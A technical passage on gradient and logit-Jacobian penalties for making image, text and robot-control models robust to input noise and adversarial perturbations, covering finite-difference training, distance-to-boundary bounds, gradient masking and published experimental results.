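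The math implementation is slower on long texts. *FlashBoB* tests the smallest GPT-2 model on sequences of 2,048 tokens, with an optimiser that needs second derivatives at every tenth step. With math attention throughout, the other steps took about 4.9 seconds each, compared with 2.3 for the new kernel, and the whole run took 3.30 hours instead of 1.52. Those second derivatives were with respect to the model's weights, but the same limitation applies to an input penalty. The slowdown is probably small for short texts, because the table of attention weights has only 400 entries per attention head for a twenty-token review, compared with about 4.2 million for 2,048 tokens.

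### Finite differences

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, avoid the second derivative altogether. They penalise the gradient of the loss ℓ in image models. Their method computes the input gradient, divides it by its length to get a direction d, and moves the input a small distance h along d. The penalty is the squared rate of change of the loss:

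‖∇ℓ(x)‖² ≈ ((ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x))/h)²

The software treats d as a constant, so training needs only ordinary backpropagation. This introduces no error when h is very small. With d fixed, the derivative of (d·∇ℓ)² with respect to any weight is 2(d·∇ℓ)(d·∂∇ℓ). This equals the derivative of ‖∇ℓ‖² because d points along ∇ℓ.

Replacing ℓ with v·z gives the logit penalty. In the toy example with v = (0.6, 0.8), the gradient of v·z is (1, 1.6), which has length 1.887. Moving the input by h = 0.01 in that direction changes v·z by 0.01887. Dividing by h, squaring and multiplying by C = 2 gives 7.12, as before. Real networks are not linear, so the result has an error that grows with the network's curvature. Finlay and Oberman consider this error useful, since penalising it discourages curvature as well.

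They found finite differences about 10 per cent faster than double backpropagation on networks for handwritten digits and about 50 per cent faster on networks for CIFAR-10. By the count above, a linear layer needs seven multiplications with finite differences and six with double backpropagation, so fewer multiplications cannot explain the speedup. It more likely comes from using only standard, well-optimised operations. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, training on four GPUs took 33 to 34 hours with the penalty and 20 hours without it.

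For language models, the main advantage is that fused attention kernels still work. The main risk is numerical precision. Many models train in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values between 2 and 4 are about 0.016 apart. A change of 0.019 in v·z is barely larger than that gap, so rounding error could obscure it. The calculation needs 32-bit numbers or a larger h, but a larger h increases the curvature error.

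### Choosing the penalty weight

Published values of λ are hard to compare because the definitions differ. Hoffman and colleagues multiply λ by ½‖J‖²_F. Varga and colleagues define their projection with v divided by √C, but their printed code omits the division. With ten classes and the same λ, the code's penalty is therefore ten times larger than the definition's. J also depends on the scale of the inputs, so a λ tuned on pixels gives little guidance for embeddings.

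Hoffman and colleagues chose λ = 0.01 by looking at accuracy on both clean and noisy digits, then used the same value on CIFAR-10 without tuning. For one CIFAR-10 network, the average ‖J‖_F fell from 115.1 to 4.0, and clean accuracy fell from 76.8 to 75.4 per cent. Larger values of λ generally made their networks more robust but less accurate on clean images. They report that the penalty can typically double the size of the disturbance needed to cause an error without much loss of clean accuracy.

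A penalty weight that is too large does far more harm than one that is slightly too small. Varga and colleagues trained a small network to reproduce the curve sin(5x) from 100 noisy points. Its mean squared error was 16.6 × 10⁻⁵ without a penalty and between 1.6 and 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ for weights from 0.003 to 0.1. The error rose to 74.9 × 10⁻⁵ at a weight of 0.3 and about 498 × 10⁻⁵ at 1, because the penalty had flattened the fitted curve. For their image classifiers, they tried weights from 0.0001 to 1 in roughly threefold steps, and a similar search is a reasonable start for text.

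### Labelled batches or unlabelled text

The pseudocode above applies the penalty to the labelled training batch, where it shares a forward pass with the task loss. Jukić and Šnajder also tested a second mode, which alternates between ordinary training on labelled examples and steps that minimise only the penalty on unlabelled text. They used 1,000 unlabelled texts per task, and this mode usually gave higher scores than the first.

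A penalty-only step does not include the task loss, so it pushes the model towards logits that never change with the input. The labelled steps then have to restore any useful sensitivity it removes. The balance depends on how often each kind of step occurs, and λ may have less influence than expected. Adam, the optimiser usually used for language models, divides each gradient by a running measure of its size. If the penalty steps have their own Adam optimiser, multiplying λ by ten leaves the updates almost unchanged, and developers have to control the penalty's strength through its learning rate or the number of penalty steps.

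Alternating penalty steps with ordinary steps limits the extra training time, because only the penalty steps need second derivatives and the ordinary steps can keep their fused attention kernels. Jukić and Šnajder's method, which also penalises hidden layers and curvature, took 3.2 times as long as usual to train Llama 2 when the unlabelled set was as large as the training set. Assuming that the extra time grows in proportion to the unlabelled text, they estimated a factor of 1.22 for 1,000 unlabelled texts and 10,000 training examples. The factor is higher for smaller training sets. RTE, an entailment task they tested, has only about 2,500 training examples, so the same 1,000 texts would raise the factor to about 1.9.

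## What a small gradient guarantees and where the guarantee ends

A small J is useful because it increases the distance between an input and the nearest input to which the model gives a different answer. A short calculation from the logits and their gradients gives that distance exactly for a linear model and estimates it for any other.

### The distance to a changed answer

Let c be the class with the highest logit and k any other class, and let g_c and g_k be their rows of J. A small change ε in the embeddings turns the gap between the two logits into roughly

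z_c − z_k + (g_c − g_k) · ε

The answer changes when this expression falls below zero. The shortest change that brings it to zero points directly against g_c − g_k and has length

r_k = (z_c − z_k) / ‖g_c − g_k‖

With more than two classes, the distance to a changed answer is the smallest r_k. The class with the second-highest logit may not be the nearest, because the gap to a class with a lower logit may close faster.

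For the toy matrix J = [[3, 0], [−1, 2]], the rows differ by (4, −2), which has length √20 ≈ 4.47. If the first logit leads by 1.2, the smallest input change that closes the gap has length 1.2/4.47 ≈ 0.27. That change is (−0.24, 0.12), which lowers the gap by 4 × 0.24 + 2 × 0.12 = 1.2.

The Frobenius norm bounds the gradient difference, since ‖g_c − g_k‖ ≤ √2‖J‖_F. To first order, the distance is therefore at least margin/(√2‖J‖_F), or 0.23 in the example. Lowering the penalty raises this lower bound as long as the margin does not shrink too.

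A guarantee for a nonlinear model requires bounding the gradient throughout a neighbourhood around the input. If ‖g_c − g_k‖ stays below G for every k at all points within distance R of the input, the answer cannot change within the smaller of R and margin/G. Hein and Andriushchenko proved a guarantee of this form in the paper that introduced the cross-Lipschitz penalty. But training with a penalty controls the gradient only at the training inputs, so G remains unknown.

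La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, call the true distance the maximal safe radius. Computing it is NP-hard, so they computed lower and upper bounds for small convolutional and recurrent text classifiers. For the lower bound, they enclosed the activation functions between linear functions and propagated a box of possible embeddings through the network. For the upper bound, they searched for word substitutions that changed the answer and measured how far these moved the embeddings. The first-order distance can be larger or smaller than the true distance, so it is neither a lower nor an upper bound.

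### Why a gradient penalty resembles adversarial training

Adversarial training minimises the loss at the worst input within some radius δ of each training example. To first order, that worst loss is

max L(x + ε) ≈ L(x) + δ‖∇L(x)‖_*, for ‖ε‖ ≤ δ

The star marks the dual norm, which depends on how the attacker's perturbation ε is limited. If the limit is on the Euclidean length of ε, the dual norm is the Euclidean length of the gradient. If every coordinate may change by up to δ, the attacker can push all of them in their worst directions at once, so the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

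At p = (0.5, 0.5), the toy model has a loss of 0.693 and a loss gradient of (−2, 1), with length 2.24. For a Euclidean radius of 0.1, the formula gives a worst loss of 0.917. The true value is 0.941, slightly higher because cross-entropy is curved.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* concludes that training on an equal mix of clean and attacked examples is equivalent, to first order, to adding (δ/2)‖∇L‖ to the loss, where δ is the attack radius. The penalty weight is therefore half the attack radius. This holds for the unsquared norm. Squaring the norm has the effect of using a larger radius for examples with steep gradients and a smaller one for the rest.

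The paper tests the equivalence on small convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. Networks trained with a loss-gradient penalty, one-step attacks or seven-step attacks had almost the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. The cross-Lipschitz penalty gave a clearly worse trade-off at high penalty weights. It equals the centred logit penalty up to a constant factor, so logit penalties may share this weakness.

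For the logit Jacobian itself, the connection is an inequality. Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, bound the first-order increase in loss:

δ‖∇L‖ = δ‖Jᵀ(p − y)‖ ≤ √2 δ‖J‖_F ≤ δ/2 + δ‖J‖²_F

The first inequality holds because the length of p − y is at most √2. The second holds because ab ≤ (a² + b²)/2. The result requires a loss whose gradient with respect to the logits is bounded, as it is for cross-entropy. It also replaces the true worst-case loss with a first-order expansion, so it bounds only an approximation and does not certify anything about the model.

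The bound is also loose. In the toy example with δ = 0.1, it is 2.14, more than twice the true worst loss of 0.941. Wu and Li therefore multiply the penalty by an adjustable factor, but the inequality may no longer hold when that factor is below 1.

Their experiment used 1,000 handwritten digits and a five-layer network. Without the penalty, test accuracy was 89.5 per cent on clean images and 69.2 per cent under a 20-step attack of Euclidean radius 0.5. The penalty raised these figures to 93.6 and 87.6 per cent and reduced the average ‖J‖²_F from 1,280 to 3.1. They also derived limits on how much worse the penalised loss can be on new data, but only for fully connected ReLU networks without biases. These limits contain the factor √(P/n), for P parameters and n training examples. For a model the size of BERT-base, with about 110 million parameters, and 10,000 examples, the factor is about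 105, so the limits would be almost uninformative even if the theory covered transformers.

### Halving every logit

If training halves every logit, the toy model's squared Jacobian norm falls from 14 to 3.5. But the margin also halves, from 1.2 to 0.6, as does the length of the row difference, from 4.47 to 2.24, so the distance to a changed answer is still 0.27. The decision boundaries have not moved, so the same input perturbations change the model's answer as before.

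This shrinkage raises the cross-entropy because smaller margins mean less probability on the correct class, and the size of the increase depends on the margin. The table compares the extra loss from halving the logits with the reduction in the penalty (λ/2)‖J‖²_F, using the same toy matrix J throughout.

| Margin before halving | Loss before | Loss after | Halving lowers the total objective if λ exceeds |
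|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.263 | 0.437 | 0.033 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.049 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.0067 | 0.0013 |

At λ = 0.01, halving the logits lowers the total loss for an example with a margin of 6, but not for one with a margin of 1.2. A fine-tuned classifier with large margins can therefore lower the penalty at first by reducing its excess confidence. This may improve its calibration, but it does not make any answer harder to change.

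On its own, a fall in ‖J‖_F or a smaller rise in loss under attack is poor evidence of robustness. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability* notes that multiplying all weights by a constant does not change the classifications but does change the cross-entropy, and therefore the measured damage. The ratio of the margin to ‖g_c − g_k‖ is a better measure because the scale of the logits cancels.

Even when sensitivity is under control, a small margin can limit the guarantee. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, computed the exact range of logits that embedding noise could produce in a small linear classifier of toxic comments. When every coordinate could move by 0.001, the logit could shift by 0.11 to 0.18 for most examples. Correctly classified toxic comments had an average logit of only 0.14, so noise of this size could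 change the classifier's answer on many of them. Thapliyal concluded that larger margins would improve certification more than further regularisation would.

### Longer embeddings

Training can also lower the penalty by lengthening the embeddings and shrinking the next layer's weights to match, which leaves the logits for every real sentence unchanged. If the embeddings grow tenfold, the toy model's first-order distance rises from 0.27 to 2.7, but the distance between any two tokens also grows tenfold. The ratio of margin to gradient does not correct for this rescaling. A fair comparison between models requires dividing the first-order distance by the average length of the embeddings or by the spacing between neighbouring tokens. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) tests adversarial training on BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type. It sets the noise radius at 1 per cent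 of the length of the text's embeddings, which has the same effect.

Layer normalisation makes it easier to shrink BERT's gradient by scaling up the embeddings. It subtracts a vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and applies a learned gain and bias to each coordinate. Before the gain and bias, the squared entries add up to the dimension d. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to bound how far the output can move. BERT normalises the sum of its token, position and segment embeddings before the first transformer layer, so multiplying all three tables by ten leaves the normalised vectors essentially unchanged, and no later layer has to compensate. Since f(10x) = f(x), the chain rule gives J(10x) = J(x)/10.

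GPT-style models mostly normalise inside each layer and carry the raw embeddings past it through a residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. Embeddings ten times longer would therefore outweigh the layers' contributions unless those also grew tenfold. Training would have to change weights throughout the model to keep its answers the same, so the trick is harder to reach by small steps.

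The embeddings are unlikely to grow tenfold in length at the small learning rates usual in fine-tuning, but growth of only 10 per cent would cut the penalty by 17 per cent. Such growth can be detected by comparing the average embedding length before and after training.

Freezing the embedding table removes the problem. J is then the derivative of a function whose inputs keep their scale, so moving scale factors between inner layers cannot change it. LoRA also avoids the problem if it adds no trainable matrices to the table. Penalising the gradient with respect to the output of BERT's first normalisation step would not be enough, because that step's gain could grow in the same way unless developers froze the gain too.

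The drawback of freezing the embedding table is that it keeps whatever neighbours pretraining produced. In the baseline classifier of Miyato and colleagues, "bad" was among the ten nearest words to "good", since the two occur in the same grammatical positions. Instead of freezing the table, they rescaled each embedding coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1 over the training text, which stops uniform growth but lets individual words move. In a pretrained transformer, this would change the inputs the later layers learned to process. Holding the table's overall norm at its pretrained value would change them less.

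### Flat at the training examples, steep between them

If the training examples are at the integers, a gradient penalty on f(x) = x − sin(2πx)/(2π) is zero, because the slope, 1 − cos(2πx), is zero at every integer. A curvature penalty at the same points would also be zero, because the second derivative is 2π sin(2πx). Yet f rises by 1 from each integer to the next, and its slope reaches 2 halfway between them. If a classifier's margin is 0.4 − f(x), the first-order estimate of the distance from x = 0 to a changed answer is infinite, while the true distance is about 0.45.

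Varga and colleagues accept that a large network can represent such step-like functions but reply that gradient descent does not find them. In their sin(5x) experiment, a larger penalty weight flattened the fitted function everywhere, not only near the 100 training points. To check whether the network lacked the capacity for steps, they added a second point (x + 0.001, y) for every training point (x, y), which forces the function to be flat there. The network fitted this data too, so it could represent the steps, but training with the penalty alone did not find them.

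This is good evidence for a curve with one input. The 100 points were on average 0.02 apart, and one full wave of sin(5x) is about 1.26 long, so the function had little room to change unexpectedly between them. But a twenty-token review in BERT-base has 15,360 input coordinates, so a few thousand training texts leave most directions around each text untested.

The evidence from higher dimensions is mixed. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability* reports that loss gradients shrank on training images and grew on test images during training, and that the difference increased with image size. Part of this may reflect confidence rather than steepness, because the loss gradient shrinks on images the network has fitted. Wu and Li avoided this ambiguity by measuring a digit classifier's accuracy under attack. With the stronger penalty, this accuracy was 98.9 per cent on training digits and 87.6 per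 cent on test digits. Most of the robustness carried over to the test digits, but the gap of 11.3 points was about twice the gap in clean accuracy.

Miyato and colleagues found that adversarial training on labelled film reviews eventually overfitted, and the loss under worst-case noise rose again on test reviews. A variant that compares predictions before and after the noise needs no labels, so they could train on 50,000 further reviews, and this loss stayed low. These results are a reason to apply a logit penalty to unlabelled text and to measure J on texts not used in training.

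### From embeddings to words

Replacing a word moves an embedding by a fixed amount, however small the change in meaning. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance from each of the 30,522 tokens in BERT-tiny, a two-layer version of BERT, to its nearest neighbour, defining distance as the largest difference in any coordinate. The median distance was 0.106 and the smallest was 0.030. For verification, they used noise radii of 0.001 to 0.002, at most 7 per cent of the smallest distance and about 1 to 2 per cent of the median.

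Training noise is also small by this standard. Miyato and colleagues got good results on film reviews with a noise radius of 5.0 for the whole review. Their word embeddings had 256 normalised coordinates, so a typical word vector had a norm of about 16, and a review of average length (239 words) had a norm of about 247. The noise was therefore about 2 per cent of the input's norm. Two words drawn at random were about 23 apart, so even if all the noise fell on one word, it would cover less than a quarter of that distance. They did not report distances between near-synonyms, which are presumably shorter.

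Zhu and colleagues argue that an attacker who can alter embeddings is strictly stronger than one who can only alter text. This is true if the size of the change is unlimited, or if the allowed radius is large enough to include the possible replacements. If the nearest token lies outside the radius, robustness to all noise within it doesn't guarantee robustness to any word replacement.

One way to close the gap is to base the radius on the distances between word embeddings. *InfoBERT* (2020) treats a word-level attack as a change of at most ε in each word's embedding, on the grounds that most such attacks choose replacements close to the original in an embedding space. But that space may not be the one the classifier uses. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) picked near-synonyms with one set of word vectors, built to keep antonyms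 apart, and classified the text with another, so two words can be close in the first set and far apart in the second.

Jia and colleagues drew a box around the vectors of all the allowed replacements for each word and trained small models to give the right answer anywhere inside it. On film reviews, accuracy under the worst substitutions they found was 75 per cent, compared with 8 per cent after normal training. A gradient penalty does not define a region like this within which the answer must stay right.

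Curvature decides how far the linear estimate can stretch. Suppose the gap between two logits falls with slope g and bends downwards at a rate of at most κ. It is then sure to stay positive up to the distance r that solves

g r + ½κr² = margin

With the toy values g = 4.47 and margin 1.2, r is 0.27 when κ = 0, 0.22 when κ = 10 and 0.12 when κ = 100. At κ = 100, a gradient penalty that reduced g to zero would extend r only to 0.15. Extending it further would require a larger margin or less curvature.

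Thapliyal tried to relate certified radii to word edits by measuring distances between the word vectors of his toy classifier. He could certify 59 per cent of correctly classified comments at a radius of 0.0001, well below the average distance between a word and its misspelling, and 26 per cent at 0.001, about the smallest distance between synonyms. He calls the comparison a heuristic because a substitution makes a large change at one position, while the noise slightly changes every position.

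In favourable cases, the guarantee can cover the replacement of a whole word. For some film reviews and a small convolutional network, La Malfa and colleagues certified a radius larger than the entire embedding space, so replacing a single word in those reviews with any other word could not change the network's answer.

### Gradient masking

Attackers often use gradients to find damaging changes, so a model can appear robust merely because its gradients are uninformative. In gradient masking, gradient-based attacks fail although small changes to the input can still produce wrong answers. The margin 0.4 − f(x) is an example. Its gradient is zero at x = 0, so an attack that starts there and follows the gradient never moves, yet the answer changes at x = 0.45.

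A penalty on input gradients can produce this effect because it flattens the function at the point where an attack begins. The loss-gradient penalty can also produce it by making the logits steeper. Adversarial training can produce it too. Zhu and colleagues cite evidence that training with only a few attack steps leaves a highly irregular loss surface that stronger attacks can exploit. In their test on CoLA, a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, RoBERTa's median worst-case rise in loss was 0.0128 after standard adversarial training and 0.0006 after ordinary fine-tuning.

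Components inside a model can also be sensitive to attack despite having small gradients. In a tiny transformer with two attention heads, Zhang and colleagues found that the loss gradient for one head was about 50,000 times smaller than for the other. Under attack, the head with the smaller gradient changed its most-attended token at 18 per cent of positions, compared with 5 per cent for the other head. Removing it because of its small gradient lowered accuracy under attack from 100 to 90 per cent.

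The simplest check for masking is to start the attack from random points. In the example above, the slope at x = 0.1 is 0.19, which an attack starting there can follow to the boundary. Zhu and colleagues started their attack from 100 random points and reached almost the same worst loss each time, then used 2,000 steps for the final measurements. Such agreement is reassuring but not conclusive. On an input small enough to test all 256 corners of the noise box, Zhang and colleagues found that random sampling combined with gradient search had missed one unstable case out of 24.

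Accuracy under attack should also keep falling as the radius and the number of steps increase. If it levels off well above zero at a very large radius, the attack is probably failing to find errors that exist. Attacking the gap between logits instead of the loss avoids the flat parts of softmax. Inputs that fool an unpenalised copy of the model are also worth trying, because finding them requires no gradients from the penalised model.

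Attacks that use only output scores, such as TextFooler, don't need gradients. If they find errors that a gradient attack misses among the same allowed changes, the gradients don't reveal all of the model's weaknesses. One can also test every single-word swap. With 50 replacements for each word of a twenty-word review, that takes 1,000 forward passes, and testing all pairs of swaps takes another 475,000. Testing every combination soon becomes impossible. Jia and colleagues counted a median of 10³¹ variants per film review.

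## Measured robustness to noise, corrupted tokens and attacks

The best robustness results for gradient penalties come from image classifiers. The main evidence on the logit penalty in language models comes from one study, which tested random noise and corrupted tokens but not attacks.

### Image models: handwritten digits

Hoffman and colleagues tested the logit penalty on a small network for handwritten digits. They first added independent Gaussian noise to every pixel. Accuracy fell less with the penalty than with weight decay or dropout, which switches off random units during training. The comparison is slightly biased towards the penalty, because they had chosen λ partly by its effect on noisy digits.

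They then used two attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) changes every pixel by 1/255 of the brightness range in the direction that raises the loss. It repeats this many times, keeping each pixel within 32/255 of its original value. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that alters the answer, which better estimates the distance to the decision boundary. The penalised network resisted both attacks better than a network with adversarial training, and combining the two methods helped further. But the adversarial training was weak because it used single steps of at most 0.01 per pixel, less than a twelfth of the total change that PGD could make.

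Hoffman and colleagues also tried defensive distillation, which trains a network with its logits divided by a large number, the temperature. The network seemed robust when they attacked it at the ordinary temperature of 1, but it failed when they adapted the attack to the defence by using the training temperature of 100.

### Image models: ImageNet

Gradient penalties long lagged behind adversarial training on larger photographs. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, closed most of the gap on ImageNet. They penalised the gradient of the loss, not the logit Jacobian, and trained only on photographs that no attack had altered. Their main model was a Swin Transformer, a transformer for images, which started from pretrained weights. The training objective was

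0.8 × cross-entropy + 1.2 × (ε/σ) × ‖∇L‖₁

The last factor is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and ε is the most that an attacker may change any pixel. Here ε is 4/255, and dividing it by σ = 0.225 converts it to the scale of the network's normalised inputs. The gradient term has a weight of 1.5ε/σ relative to the cross-entropy, so to first order the model trains against pixel changes of 6/255, which is 1.5 times the largest change in the main test.

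That test was AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. Some use the model's gradients with several loss functions, and others use only its outputs, so gradient masking is more likely to be noticed. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly.

| Training | Clean images | Attack of 1/255 | Attack of 2/255 | Attack of 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
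| Loss-gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 |
| Adversarial, 3 attack steps | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 |

At a radius of 4/255, the penalised model reached 92 per cent of the adversarially trained model's accuracy. The gap was much smaller for weaker attacks, although Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues note that adversarial training at a smaller radius might have widened it. In a separate test with 100 PGD steps, both models' accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the radius grew, which is further evidence against masking.

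The penalty still lowered clean accuracy by about six points. A slightly heavier penalty raised accuracy under attack to 52.48 per cent and lowered clean accuracy by another 1.5 points. On the same eight GPUs, a batch took 0.75 seconds with ordinary training, 1.85 with the penalty and 2.94 with adversarial training. The penalty therefore multiplied training time by about 2.5, somewhat more than the doubling expected from counting matrix multiplications.

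They also tested whether the gradient's direction matters, apart from its size. For each image, they picked a class, usually a likely one, and rewarded the network for aligning that class's logit gradient with the edges in the image. This term did not penalise the gradient's length, yet accuracy under the 4/255 attack reached 35.02 per cent, so a small gradient is not the only way to make image models robust. The method does not carry over directly to text because word embeddings have no obvious counterpart to edges.

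### Smooth activations

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute much of their success to smooth activation functions. To test this, they replaced the ReLU units in ResNet-50, an older type of image network, with GELU or SiLU, two smooth functions of similar shape. They briefly retrained each version to recover its accuracy, then applied either the gradient penalty or adversarial training, with the same settings for every activation function.

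| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: AutoAttack | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| GELU | 60.34 | 30.00 | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 | 60.58 | 33.40 |

Switching from ReLU to GELU raised accuracy under attack by 23 points with the gradient penalty, but by only one point with adversarial training. This is probably because a ReLU network's input gradient changes in jumps, so the penalty has no reliable slope for gradient descent to follow. Varga and colleagues did not have this problem when training small ReLU networks, so it may arise only at the high penalty weights needed to withstand attacks.

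BERT uses GELU and Llama 2 uses SwiGLU, a gated unit built from SiLU, while Meta's OPT text generators use ReLU. If the ImageNet result carried over to language models, a strong penalty should work better on BERT and Llama 2 than on OPT. But OPT also has smooth attention steps, which ResNet-50 lacks, so ResNet-50 is a poor guide to how much ReLU would matter in OPT.

With a strong penalty, even smooth networks failed to train if the initial learning rate was too high or the optimiser did not adapt its step sizes. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues therefore used an Adam-type optimiser and a warm-up learning rate of 0.00001. Language-model fine-tuning already uses similar settings, so this should be less of a problem for text.

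### The main study of language models

Jukić and Šnajder compared the logit penalty with other methods on BERT, three sizes of OPT (125 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters) and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They trained all the weights of BERT and the two smaller OPT models at a learning rate of 0.00002. For OPT-6.7B and Llama 2, they trained LoRA matrices of rank 8 at 0.0001.

The tasks came from GLUE, a standard collection of English language tests. Two use single sentences. The model judges whether a sentence is grammatical in CoLA and whether a film review is favourable in SST-2. In MRPC and QQP, it judges whether two texts mean the same, and in STS-B it rates their similarity from 0 to 5. In MNLI and RTE, it judges whether one text follows from another, and in QNLI whether a passage answers a question. Jukić and Šnajder capped the four largest training sets at 10,000 examples.

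Each experiment used five random seeds, and the scores are averages over the eight tasks. These averages combine accuracy, F1 (which balances missed cases against false alarms) and two correlation measures, so a score of 0.70 does not mean that 70 per cent of answers were correct. All scores come from GLUE's development sets, public labelled data meant for checking models during development. Choosing settings on the same data would make the scores optimistic, though this is more likely to favour the paper's own method than the logit penalty, which served as a baseline.

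The preprint reports robustness tests for only one version of the logit penalty, which alternates ordinary training with penalty steps on 1,000 unlabelled texts. It gives a penalty constant only for JacHess, the method it proposes, which also smooths hidden layers. Without the constant for the logit penalty, it is hard to know whether a stronger penalty would have done better.

### Noise on the embeddings

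The logit penalty should help most against random noise on the embeddings, because the typical effect of such noise on the logits is proportional to ‖J‖_F, which the penalty reduces.

The main plot of the embedding-noise test leaves out the logit penalty. It compares ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 2 with JacHess and Cross-Hölder regularisation, which penalises the Hessian of the logits as well as the Jacobian. In the 2024 preprint of *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models*, Jukić and Šnajder explained that they omitted the logit penalty to avoid clutter, because Cross-Hölder generally did better in this test. They added that Cross-Hölder did not significantly improve on ordinary fine-tuning. The logit penalty therefore probably gave little or no protection against embedding noise.

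Jukić's thesis, *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025), also compares only ordinary fine-tuning, Cross-Hölder and JacHess under noise. Accuracy fell least sharply with JacHess.

The weak result has at least two possible explanations. The penalty may have been too light to change J much, or it may have shrunk the margins along with J, leaving the answers as easy to change as before. Measuring J and the margins before and after training would help distinguish the two, but the study reports neither for the logit penalty.

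### Corrupted tokens

In the second test, Jukić and Šnajder replaced random tokens with the "unknown" marker after fine-tuning. The table shows results for the lowest and highest corruption rates. The OPT-1.3B row comes from the preprint, which has no results for L2 regularisation (a penalty on large weights) or for the 5 per cent rate.

| Model | Tokens replaced | No regularisation | L2 | Logit penalty |
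|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 5% | 0.736 | 0.730 | 0.744 |
| BERT | 20% | 0.671 | 0.677 | 0.680 |
| OPT-125M | 5% | 0.687 | 0.694 | 0.699 |
| OPT-125M | 20% | 0.613 | 0.639 | 0.642 |
| OPT-1.3B | 20% | 0.743 | not reported | 0.759 |
| OPT-6.7B | 5% | 0.839 | 0.846 | 0.845 |
| OPT-6.7B | 20% | 0.787 | 0.792 | 0.799 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5% | 0.852 | 0.857 | 0.848 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20% | 0.786 | 0.793 | 0.804 |

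The logit penalty raised the score by between 0.009 (BERT) and 0.029 (OPT-125M) when 20 per cent of tokens were replaced. It lowered Llama 2's score by 0.004 when 5 per cent were replaced. JacHess did better than the logit penalty in every comparison.

The drop in score between clean and corrupted text is a better measure of robustness than the corrupted-text score alone, which could be higher just because the clean-text score is higher. At 20 per cent corruption, Llama 2's score fell by 0.082 without regularisation and by 0.059 with it. Regularisation reduced the drop from 0.081 to 0.062 for OPT-125M, but only from 0.081 to 0.073 for BERT and from 0.057 to 0.051 for OPT-6.7B. These results do not show the disadvantage for ReLU models that the ImageNet experiments would suggest. The regularisation penalty may have been too weak for the activation function to matter.

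The table of corruption results gives no standard deviations, so any single difference of about 0.01 could be due to chance. It is more persuasive that all five models improved at corruption rates of 10, 15 and 20 per cent. If the penalty had no effect and the models were independent, all five would improve at a given rate with a probability of 1 in 32. But the models share the same tasks and development sets, so they are not fully independent.

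L2 regularisation gives much of the same benefit with almost no extra computation. Across the four models and four corruption rates with results for both methods, the average gain over no regularisation was 0.010 for the logit penalty and 0.006 for L2. The logit penalty scored higher in 12 of the 16 comparisons, but it also used 1,000 extra texts.

The logit penalty's average gain rose from about 0.006 at 5 per cent corruption to 0.017 at 20 per cent, although a penalty on J targets small changes and should help most at the lowest corruption rate. The gain from L2, which does not directly target input sensitivity, also rose, from 0.003 to 0.011. Part of the logit penalty's benefit may therefore come from a general regularising effect.

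### Why random replacement is not an attack

Random token replacement measures how often typical damage makes a model fail, so a model can do well on this test and still fail against an attacker who searches for damage that works. For example, there are 4,845 ways to choose four tokens to replace in a twenty-token review. If one in twenty of these choices changes the model's answer, a random test will find the answer unchanged 95 per cent of the time, but an attacker who can try every choice will find about 242 that change it.

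The corruption test also uses only one replacement, the marker for "unknown", which rarely occurs in ordinary text. TextFooler instead searches for the most damaging near-synonym, and it cut BERT's accuracy on film reviews by 77 points by changing about 6 per cent of the words. In Jukić and Šnajder's study, replacing 5 per cent of tokens at random lowered BERT's average score by only 0.016. The tasks differ, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

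Random replacement can also remove the information needed to answer. If the marker replaces "superb" in "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", a human reader could not tell whether the review is favourable. So a falling score under random replacement reflects both model errors and questions that no longer have a clear answer. A good word-substitution attack avoids this problem because it preserves the meaning and therefore the correct answer.

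Jukić and Šnajder report no tests against word substitution, worst-case embedding noise or attacks adapted to the penalty, so their results cannot show how the penalised models would fare against an attacker. A useful test would run TextFooler afresh on each penalised model, because the altered texts that fool a penalised model may differ from those that fool an ordinary one. It would also set the same limits on the number of changed words and queries for every model.

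### Vision-language-action models

A related penalty has had some success in robot control. Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and choose a robot's movements. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, added a gradient penalty to the reinforcement learning that adapts such a model to new tasks. For an observation s and a chosen action a, the penalty is

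min(‖∇_s log π(a|s)‖², G)

Here π(a|s) is the probability of the action, and G is an upper limit that prevents very large penalties. Above G the term is constant, so its gradient is zero and it does not reduce the most extreme sensitivities.

If a softmax chooses among separate actions, the robot penalty lies between the logit penalty and the loss-gradient penalty. For the toy matrix J = [[3, 0], [−1, 2]], ignoring the limit, its average over the model's own choices is 5 at p = (0.5, 0.5) and 1.8 at p = (0.9, 0.1). It shrinks as the model becomes more confident, but more slowly than the squared loss gradient, which falls from 5 to 0.2 if the first answer is correct.

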